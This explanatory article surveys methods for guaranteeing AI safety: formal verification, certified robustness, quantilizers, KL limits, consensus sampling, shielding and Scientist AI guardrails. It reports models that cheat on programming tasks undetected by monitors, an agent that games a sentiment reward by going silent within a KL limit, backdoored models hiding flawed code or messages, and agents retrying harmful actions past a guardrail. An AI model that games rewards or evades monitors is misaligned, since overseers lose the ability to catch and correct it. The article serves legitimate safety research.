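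A similar reward can repair some of the damage afterwards. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model that cheated on 86.3% of programming problems. The monitor caught 1.4% of that cheating. They rewarded informative reasoning, with more weight on cases where the reasoning was least informative, and used an adaptive multiplier to limit changes in how the model turned a given chain of thought into an answer. After this training, the model cheated on 26.6% of problems and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of problems to about 17%.

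This is a large improvement but far from a guarantee, and Anwar and colleagues haven't yet established whether it lasts through further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Developers also can't read a model's reasoning about an input that they can't produce. A monitor could read that reasoning when the trigger arrives in deployment, but the monitor would then have to stop the model from acting, because training could no longer prevent the failure.

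## Can acceptable behaviour be proved, and what does the proof cost in performance?

In verification, a computer proves that a model meets a specification on every input in a stated set, which can include inputs nobody has produced. A specification is a precise statement of a property the model must have. Researchers can verify image classifiers, but so far only for slight changes to each picture and with a considerable loss of accuracy.

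### Pushing an interval through a network

Suppose a tiny network controls whether a taxi stays stopped behind a school bus. Its inputs are the brightness of the bus's lights, x₁, which the sensors put at 0.5, and the distance to the bus, x₂, which they put at 0.2. Either reading could be off by up to 0.1. The first layer calculates

h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂,

and the output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.35. The taxi stays stopped if the output is positive. (Most networks also replace negative values with zero after each layer, but here h₁ and h₂ are always positive.)

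Nobody can test every pair of readings in these ranges, so interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest values each number in the network could take. h₁ is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Its highest value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. In the same way, h₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The output therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.35 = −0.05 and 1.1 − 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.95.

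For a layer with weights W and constants b, the rule turns an interval with centre c and half-width r into one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. Applying the rule to every layer takes little more work than running the network twice.

The taxi stays stopped throughout these ranges, because the output equals x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.35, which never falls below 0.15. The lower bound of −0.05 is too loose to prove this. It combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.6, and x₁ can't be both at once.

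A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem. If it treats values of x₁ below and above 0.5 separately, the lower bounds are 0.05 and 0.15, both positive, which completes the proof. Repeated splitting, called branch and bound, can settle any question of this kind, but the number of pieces may double with every split. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Good verifiers split much more selectively, but exact verification is NP-hard and can still take exponential time.

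### Training a network that is easy to verify

The same behaviour can be easy or hard to prove, depending on the weights. A network with one hidden unit that calculates x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.35 gives the same outputs as the taxi's network, but interval bounds give its exact range, 0.15 to 0.75, without splitting. Certified training searches for weights like these. For each training example, it calculates interval bounds on the outputs and the highest loss those bounds allow, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

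Adversarial training uses the loss on one bad input found by an attack, which is at most the true worst-case loss. An interval bound may include outputs that no input produces, so the loss it gives is at least the true worst-case loss. Training on the interval bound alone tends to make a network too cautious and inaccurate.

The best recent methods mix the two losses. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first trained a network adversarially. They then trained a second network of the same design to match the first one's answers when under attack, with an added interval term to keep its bounds tight. The mixed loss isn't a valid bound on the worst case, so a separate verifier has to check the finished network. Replacing the intervals with more precise bounds usually produces worse networks, apparently because the loss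 becomes harder to optimise.

Intervals can also cover a network's weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a method for calculating a certified bound on the loss that holds for every setting of the weights within a given range. For example, if the taxi's first weight could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1, h₁ would lie between 0.75 and 0.85 for the original readings. The bound would still hold after further training, as long as every weight stayed inside its range.

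### The cost in accuracy

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In one common test, an attacker may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The table combines leaderboard figures from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, with Melis and colleagues' results for a single small network trained in two ways:

| Classifier | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack | Provably correct |
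|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 99.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Most robust classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard | 93.6% | 75.3% | not reported |
| Small network, adversarial training | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Same small network, certified training | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The last column gives the share of test pictures for which a verifier proved that no permitted change leads to a wrong answer. For the adversarially trained network, the verifier could not prove this for any of the first ten pictures, with 1,000 seconds for each. The network may well be robust on many of them, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

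Making the small network provable therefore lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 20 percentage points, in addition to any accuracy already lost to adversarial training. Weaker guarantees reduce accuracy less. When the attacker could change each value by only 2 levels, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.2%, and the verifier could prove 65.1% of the answers. SortNet, a different kind of network, does somewhat better at 8 levels, with 40.4% of its answers provable and 54.8% correct on unaltered pictures.

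Adversarial training alone also reduces accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On unaltered pictures, the robust classifiers were on average 7.7 to 29.5 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, depending on the benchmark and attack type. Some of this gap exists because robust classifiers often use older designs. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary classifier with exactly the same design, the average gap was 4.0 to 14.0 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so more recent methods may do better.

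Progress on proofs has been slow for larger changes. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several methods equally carefully and compared their best tradeoffs between ordinary and provable accuracy. Newer methods were clearly better for changes of 2 levels, but for changes of 8 levels all the methods gave broadly similar results, and plain interval training, which dates from 2018, was still among the best for some tradeoffs. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same pictures they use for the final test, which inflates the scores.

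Verification is slow even for these small networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, checking the selected networks from one training method took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks came out best.

Each proof is a worst-case guarantee for a tiny set of inputs around one picture. The share of future pictures that will come with a proof is an average, which can change if the distribution of pictures shifts. A user can run the verifier on a new picture, but without knowing the right label, they can learn only that small changes won't alter the network's answer, which may still be wrong.

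### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network's internals, so it works for much larger networks than methods that do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. If the network labels most of the noisy copies "school bus", a small change to the original picture can't change that answer.

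Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and 90% of noisy copies come out as "school bus". If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d as well. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share can fall. Cohen and colleagues proved that even for the worst possible network, the share is still at least

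Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. A move of 0.3 leaves the share at 75% or more. It can't fall to 50% until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(0.9), or about 0.64, so the answer is certain to stay the same up to that distance. When there are many classes, the general formula for the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the share of the most common answer and p_B the share of the runner-up. No larger radius follows from these shares alone.

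The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Limiting this distance restricts the total change to a picture, while the interval tests limit the change to each value, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

The method has to estimate the true shares from a sample. With 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, it can't certify a share above about 99.93%, even if every copy gets the same answer. That limits the radius to about 3.2σ. The guarantee is also only high-confidence, since up to one in 1,000 certificates could be false.

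More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, try to avoid this tradeoff by choosing the noise level separately for each picture. They proved that the certificate remains valid if the chosen level is the same everywhere within the certified distance, and they use a second smoothed network to choose the level and certify that it doesn't change. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures classified correctly with a certificate at each distance:

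| Noise level | Distance 0 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.25 | Distance 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Chosen for each picture | 70.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

Choosing the level for each picture makes the tradeoff less severe but doesn't eliminate it. It extends the certificates to larger distances, but a fixed level of 0.5 does slightly better at distances up to 1.25.

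Smoothing has improved a great deal on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a distance of 0.5. A fixed-noise model in Sun and colleagues' comparison certifies 64.4%, using a classifier with 305 million weights and a still larger network that removes the noise first. But Sun and colleagues' method took about 23 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 picture on a powerful graphics card, which is much too long for a car in traffic.

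### Must robustness and accuracy conflict?

Researchers disagree about whether these losses are inevitable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the conflict can be inherent in a task, using an artificial dataset with one strong clue and many weak ones.

Suppose the strong clue is +1 or −1 and matches the right class 95% of the time. There are also 100 weak clues, each of which averages 0.3 in the direction of the right class, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak clues reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.6 can reverse the average and make that classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A shift of 0.6 can't change the sign of the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only the sign of that clue is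 right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

No training method can avoid this choice on such data. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered data can be right at most pδ/(1 − p) of the time under attack, where p is the reliability of the strong clue. If p is 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

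Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that in common datasets of real pictures, different classes are further apart than twice the size of the usual attacks. An altered picture is therefore always closer to its original than to any picture of another class. A classifier that labelled each picture by its nearest real example could in principle be both perfectly accurate and robust. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from training methods and from having too few examples.

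The two results are compatible because one concerns an artificial dataset and the other concerns the pictures people actually use. For those pictures, Yang and colleagues' argument seems stronger, but it shows only that a good classifier exists. A developer still has to find that classifier using a limited sample of pictures.

Later results suggest that the loss in ordinary accuracy depends heavily on the method. One system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one comes within 4.3 points of the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to Bunzel. In Kaulen and colleagues' tests, better tuning alone improved the ordinary accuracy of one older certified method by almost 6 points. But no robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison matches the best ordinary one. The average gap is 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 points on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but ten times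 as many classes and a tenth as many examples of each. The shortage of examples could explain the larger gap, but so could the finer distinctions between classes.

### Complexity

Christiano sees complexity and specification as the two main obstacles to verifying advanced AI. Complexity is the difficulty of proving anything about a model that does interesting computation. He thinks developers might overcome it if they can train the model to be easy to verify and only need to prove an easy property that the model satisfies with slack.

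Slack means that the model satisfies the property by a wide margin, so a crude bound is enough to prove it. If the constant in the taxi's network were 0.6 instead of 0.35, the original interval bound would be 0.2 instead of −0.05, and the proof would need no splitting.

The image results are only a weak test of this idea because robustness is hard to guarantee. A classifier has to draw boundaries between classes somewhere, and a proof for every picture requires every boundary to keep some distance from every picture, so robustness is closely tied to the classification task. Proving a property as simple as a speed limit could reduce performance much less.

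Proofs about language models are at a very early stage. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers (the type of network behind today's chatbots) trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. Each additional position multiplies the number of runs by 64, so this method is impractical for a prompt of ordinary length.

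Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs by working out how the models computed their answers. The shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but a more accurate understanding of the model improved the bounds. Small errors with no obvious pattern remain a difficulty because they add up across the parts of a model. The proofs concern average accuracy, so they don't rule out a failure on any particular input.

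### Specification

A verifier also needs an exact statement of what to prove. For image classification, "the label must not change" is enough, but nobody has a similarly exact statement of "the answer must not be harmful". Christiano considers this, at first sight, the more serious obstacle, and he suggests three partial solutions.

One option is to use a slow, trustworthy model of an overseer as the specification. Developers would need the slow model only to verify a fast model before deployment. Another option is to start with a simple overseer that people already trust, then use each verified model to help build the overseer for the next one. This still requires a trusted model at the start, perhaps for a narrow range of questions.

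Christiano's third suggestion is to do without a complete specification and give an adversary more freedom than any real attacker has. Interval bounds already allow this extra freedom. For the taxi, they treat h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.9 as possible at the same time, although no input produces both. This makes the adversary's search easy and the proof short. Christiano would have an overseer judge imaginary attacks as well as real ones, much as pseudo-inputs extend adversarial training to situations nobody can produce. The result would be closer to statistical evidence than to a traditional proof.

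The commenter who doubted that adversarial training could find every failure also objected to using an overseer as the specification. Most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, but an overseer's judgments are slow and limited in number. Developers would have to generalize from them to all possible inputs.

Christiano replied that if the specification takes only somewhat more compute to run than the model, the compute needed for verification should also increase only somewhat. As with adversarial training, the number of queries could still far exceed the number needed for training unless the property is easy to satisfy. A bigger difficulty may be proving that a model always satisfies an overseer that is itself a neural network, because the verifier has to calculate bounds for both networks. Interval bounds become looser with depth, so a large and careful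 overseer could make the bounds useless even if queries took no compute.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proofs from a model's outputs to their effects on the world. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
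- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

For a driverless car, the specification could be a ranked set of traffic rules, and the world model could describe the roads, the weather, the car's parts and the behaviour of other people. While the car drives, monitors would check that the world model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, a simpler backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of essential rules.

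The first argument for this approach is that testing can miss failures caused by distribution shift or hidden triggers. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Their most important argument is that people wouldn't have to understand or trust the AI. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. A powerful, opaque AI could therefore write both the software and the proof that it is safe. For example, a language model could translate a program into another programming language and prove that the two versions do the same thing. Nobody would have to verify the language model, so its complexity wouldn't be an obstacle, and its performance wouldn't suffer as long as it could find the proofs.

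People would still have to trust the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this bound is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over a million, so a long deployment requires extraordinary accuracy, as it does with testing.

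Critics may object that the world is too complex to model that accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

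This last reply is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee has to cover every course of events that matters, while a plan succeeds if the AI can predict one well enough. People may also be unable to check an AI's predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable.

They suggest instead that the world model allow for a range of possible human behaviour and that the proof cover all of it. The wider that range, the less the system can safely do. In Austin, for example, a Waymo car drove past a school bus after a remote assistant answered its question wrongly. A proof that assumed correct answers would have allowed this. Covering every possible answer would have kept the car stopped, even in cases where the assistant was right.

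Proofs can also fail because the world model leaves something out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified computer systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. In November 2025, ARIA said it had decided to abandon the selection process for the programme's machine-learning arm (ARIA, 2025). It also expanded the work on mathematical tools, which had focused mainly on controlling physical systems, to include verifying software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress in frontier AI had led the programme to narrow its focus by May 2026 to these tools and their use in cybersecurity.

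ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* proposes an open-source toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work quickly. These are aims, not results, and they are narrower than the original vision. Software is a sensible place to start because people can often write down exactly what a program should do, and proving that it does so requires only a small world model. But such a proof doesn't limit what an AI agent does with the program.

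## Can limits placed around a trained model supply the guarantee?

A guarantee can apply to a whole system even if nobody can prove anything about the trained network inside it. A taxi with a mechanical speed limiter can't exceed 200 miles an hour, however badly its network drives, and engineers can confirm this by checking only the limiter. Most harms are harder to measure than speed, so researchers have proposed other limits, such as restricting how far a model may depart from trusted behaviour or checking each action before it happens. Every such limit depends on an assumption about something outside the network, and it usually reduces performance.

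### Quantilizers

A system that always takes the highest-scoring action is dangerous if the score leaves something out. For example, a system told to make money on the stock market may cause a crash if its score doesn't penalize crashes.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

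Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the total probability, so it multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero. (An action on the borderline may gain less.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm from action a, which can't be negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base.

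Suppose people take a disastrous action one time in a million, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer then takes a disastrous action at most one time in 10,000. A maximiser would take one every time if disastrous actions scored highest. The quantilizer's bound holds for every measure of harm, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

No other rule with this bound can achieve a higher average score than a quantilizer. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base, the bound would fail whenever all the harm came from that action. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible within this limit by giving the top actions as much extra probability as it allows.

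The guarantee limits performance. With q at 0.01, a quantilizer does roughly as well as the best of a hundred attempts by the base. Matching a result that people achieve once in a million attempts would require a q of one in a million. If the base risk is also one in a million, the bound is then 100%, so it rules out nothing.

MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly over repeated decisions. Suppose a system makes two decisions and uses a q of 0.125 for each. If the harms from the two decisions add up, the total is at most 8 times the base's. But if harm comes only from certain combinations of decisions, it could be 64 times the base's. A trading system that makes a million buy-or-sell choices could encode a harmful computer program in its trades. Each trade would look ordinary, although someone trading at random would practically never produce that program. Quantilizing the whole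 sequence as one action restores the original bound but gives up more performance.

The forum post *when to use quantilization* examines another assumption, that an action's hidden effects are only harmful. If ordinary actions have both large hidden benefits and large hidden harms, people may do well on balance, while a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. In that case, only exact imitation of the base has a guarantee. According to the post, quantilizers suit tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough, and where people have expressed everything important in the score or in their own behaviour. The post leaves open whether any realistic and valuable task meets these conditions.

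### Limits on KL divergence

Developers of language models already restrict departures from a base policy, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and a base policy β, it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)).

This is the average, over the actions that the trained policy takes, of the logarithm of how much more likely training has made them.

A quantilizer with q at 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6, because it makes no action more than 100 times as likely as under the base. But a KL limit of 4.6 gives much less protection than the quantilizer. If the base causes a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer causes one at most one time in 10,000, while another policy within the KL limit could cause one 38% of the time. The limit applies only to an average, so nearly all of the divergence can come from one action.

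A KL limit does prevent a policy from taking any action that the base never takes, since that would make the divergence infinite. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the base is usually a learned imitation of people. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that also takes the action one time in a thousand can have zero divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

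Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. One explanation is that the person behaves normally until some new event occurs and then does whatever earns the most reward. Until the event, this fits the evidence as well as the explanation that the person always behaves normally. If it takes only 10 more bits to write down, the imitator gives it at least 1/1,024 as much weight. A reward-seeking agent can wait for the event and then follow this pattern indefinitely, adding only about 7 nats in total to its KL divergence from the imitator. A realistic pattern would take more bits and add more divergence, but the amount added would still not grow with time.

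More training data hardly helps, because the agent needs only an event that is both simple and unprecedented. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows extremely slowly. They compare this with driverless cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and they trained an agent to play the teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 per conversation. With the limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it added very little.

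With the limit of 10, the agent managed this less consistently. But that limit corresponds to behaviour that the base would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations better than the agent's about 85% of the time with the limit of 10 and 89% of the time with the limit of 20. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that its imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't show an agent waiting for a new event or taking control of its own reward, which current systems are too weak to do.

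The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 3% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. When the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set is large enough, it includes a correct model of the person with high probability. When it does, a KL limit to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit to the person, and it prevents the system from doing anything the person would never do.

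This is a high-confidence guarantee, but it doesn't cover acts that the person rarely does, which can still become much more common under a KL limit. The exact method can't be computed in practice, and nobody has trained a language model that approximates it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit superhuman performance, though they expect the result to be "decently superhuman".

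### Choosing among a model's responses

Developers can also restrict what a model writes without changing its weights. The simplest method samples N responses and returns the one with the best score. The returned response can be harmful only if at least one of the N is, so, as with a quantilizer, the risk is bounded. It is at most N times the risk of a single response, however poor the scorer is.

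Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate a fixed multiplier for cost in advance, much as Huang and colleagues do, but use it to score the model's outputs rather than to train the model. The approach is exactly justified only for methods that sample whole responses. For methods that adjust each token as it is generated, the multiplier is a heuristic, because the right adjustment depends on every way the response could continue. In tests on a Llama model, choosing among whole responses gave the best tradeoff of any method that left the weights unchanged, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

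As in Safe RLHF, the limit applies only to the average cost, as measured by a learned cost model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) instead sets minimum scores for qualities such as harmlessness and maximises helpfulness subject to them. The paper uses a harmlessness threshold above which GPT-4 had judged over 90% of responses harmless, so nearly one in ten of the responses that pass could still be harmful.

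### Agreement among models

Hubinger's 2019 essay suggests training several models and producing an output only if they all agree on it. One acceptable model is then enough to block an unacceptable output. If each of three models has an independent 10% chance of being unacceptable, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are. But if they would all learn the same flaw from the same data, the chance is still 10%. The extra models also take more compute to train.

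Two language models almost never write exactly the same long answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare the probabilities that models give to an answer. Their algorithm takes k models, the number s that the developer believes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
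2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output fails, start again, and abstain after R failures.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. An attacker has trained one of them to write a program with a hidden security flaw, which it does 20% of the time. Each of the other two would write this program one time in a million. The average of the two smallest probabilities is one in a million, and the average of all three is about 6.7%. The program's chance of passing is the first average divided by the second, so it passes only about once in every 67,000 times it comes up. A program that all three models are equally likely to write always passes.

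In any round, the chance that the algorithm both draws and accepts a given output is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average for the s safest models. Adding up all unsafe outputs over R rounds gives

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

If R is 10 and the safest models have an average risk of one in a million, the risk is at most one in 100,000. The bound holds for every prompt, and nobody has to define "unsafe" or know which models are safe. This helps against harms that inspection can't find. For example, a model can hide a message in an image so that it is provably undetectable from the image alone, but the model may give that image a far higher probability than the other models do.

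The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains. If two of the three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, where 1 would mean identical distributions, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. That is 35% for 10 rounds and 0.5% for 50, but using 50 rounds also makes the risk bound five times looser. For long answers, even harmless models may overlap so little that the algorithm almost always abstains. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers.

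Consensus sampling was tested on images from 30 prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The paper describes this test as a sanity check. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third was unusually easy to catch because it gave its own images a probability of 100%.

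Shared flaws defeat both consensus sampling and Hubinger's simpler version. An attacker who plants a trigger in one of three models gains little, but some jailbreaks work on many models at once. If even the safest models give a harmful answer half the time, the bound is at least 100% for any R above 1. Information leaks can also add up over repeated use. With R at 10, an untrustworthy model can leak at most about 3.5 bits per response, but that could amount to 3,500 bits over 1,000 responses.

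*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) calls this control of risk only partial and proposes a version that also tries to identify which models are unsafe for a given task. Removing an untrustworthy model could reduce repeated leaks, but it wouldn't help against a flaw that all the models share.

### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a program that checks an agent's actions against a formal model of the environment and blocks any that could lead to a forbidden state. To build one, engineers first mark the forbidden states. They then mark every state in which every action could lead to a marked state, and repeat this until they find no more. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

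Suppose a taxi has to stop before a line behind a school bus. In the engineers' model, the taxi can change its speed by 5 metres per second at the start of each second, and then travels at the new speed for that second. Stopping from 15 metres per second therefore takes 15 metres (10 + 5), and stopping from 10 takes 5 metres. The taxi is now 20 metres from the line and travelling at 10 metres per second:

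| Action | Distance left after one second | Distance then needed to stop | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 15 | 5 m | 15 m | Block |
| Stay at 10 | 10 m | 5 m | Allow |
| Slow to 5 | 15 m | 0 m | Allow |

Speeding up wouldn't take the taxi over the line within the next second, but it would make crossing unavoidable. If the model is right and the taxi starts in an unmarked state, it will never cross the line, whatever its network proposes. This worst-case guarantee also holds during training and requires no analysis of the network.

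The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. On an icy road where braking reduces the speed by only 2.5 metres per second each second, stopping from 10 metres per second takes 15 metres (7.5 + 5 + 2.5). The shield would still let the taxi keep driving at 10 for another second, and the taxi would then slide 5 metres past the line. Braking at once would have stopped it in time. A shield that always used the icy-road braking rate would prevent this, but it would also force the taxi to brake earlier on dry roads.

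A shield also needs correct information about the current state, so a wrong answer like the remote assistant's in Austin could make it fail. Exact calculation becomes difficult in complex environments, because just ten quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion states. For a language model, nobody can list the forbidden states, and there are proven limits on what rule-based gatekeepers can catch.

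### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for pioneering work on deep learning, proposes using a trained predictor instead of fixed rules. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build the predictor, and the work was still in progress in November 2026.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a system called Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems, including powerful agents. Scientist AI would predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would lead to harm, and the guardrail would reject the action if this probability crossed a threshold. For example, if an agent proposed to install a software patch, Scientist AI would estimate the likely benefits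 and harms and how uncertain they were.

The guarantee then depends on the predictor's honesty and accuracy. *AI Safety* (2026) describes two features of the predictor's training that should help. "Consequence-invariant" training is meant to keep the predictor from choosing its predictions for their effects. The training data also separate what people claim from what is true. If an advertisement calls a product safe, the predictor learns that someone made this claim, not that the product is safe.

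*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) provides theorems for a predictor with such a guardrail. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by α or more, compared with abstaining. For example, if α is log 2 and the estimated risk when abstaining is one in a million, the guardrail withholds any prediction that would raise the estimated risk to about two in a million or more. The theorems give a high-confidence guarantee by limiting the probability that training produces a predictor that raises the odds of harm above a chosen threshold despite the guardrail. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has made a formal safety case for the approach.

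Abstaining isn't always safe. A taxi on a motorway can't do nothing while its guardrail rejects one action after another. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* accepts that an agent needs a cautious default action and that cases where abstaining is risky require a separate analysis. Finding a safe default is easy for a chatbot, which can refuse to answer, but much harder for a system already controlling something.

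Estimates of harm can also fail in very unlikely situations. The probability of harm given some premise X is P(harm and X)/P(X), which is undefined if the predictor assigns X a probability of zero and unreliable if P(X) is tiny. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests rejecting questions whose premises are too unlikely. This is cautious, but it could make the system unavailable in the unprecedented situations where people most need an answer.

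A threshold for each action also doesn't limit the total risk, because small risks add up over many actions. Keeping the total to 1% over a million independent actions would need a threshold of about one in 100 million. Such a low threshold would block many useful actions and require extremely accurate predictions.

The predictor's mistakes matter more if an agent can keep trying. If the predictor wrongly clears one harmful action in a thousand and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits a thousand harmful variations will probably get at least one through. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls. These would catch some of its mistakes, unless they all miss the same actions as the predictor.

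## Do impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee?

No method yet provides a full guarantee for a high-performing model, and some researchers have published proofs that no method could. Most of these theorems are about all possible models, including ones built to be impossible to check. A developer needs only one good model and can choose one that is easy to check, so such a theorem may not limit what the developer can achieve.

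### No program can check every program

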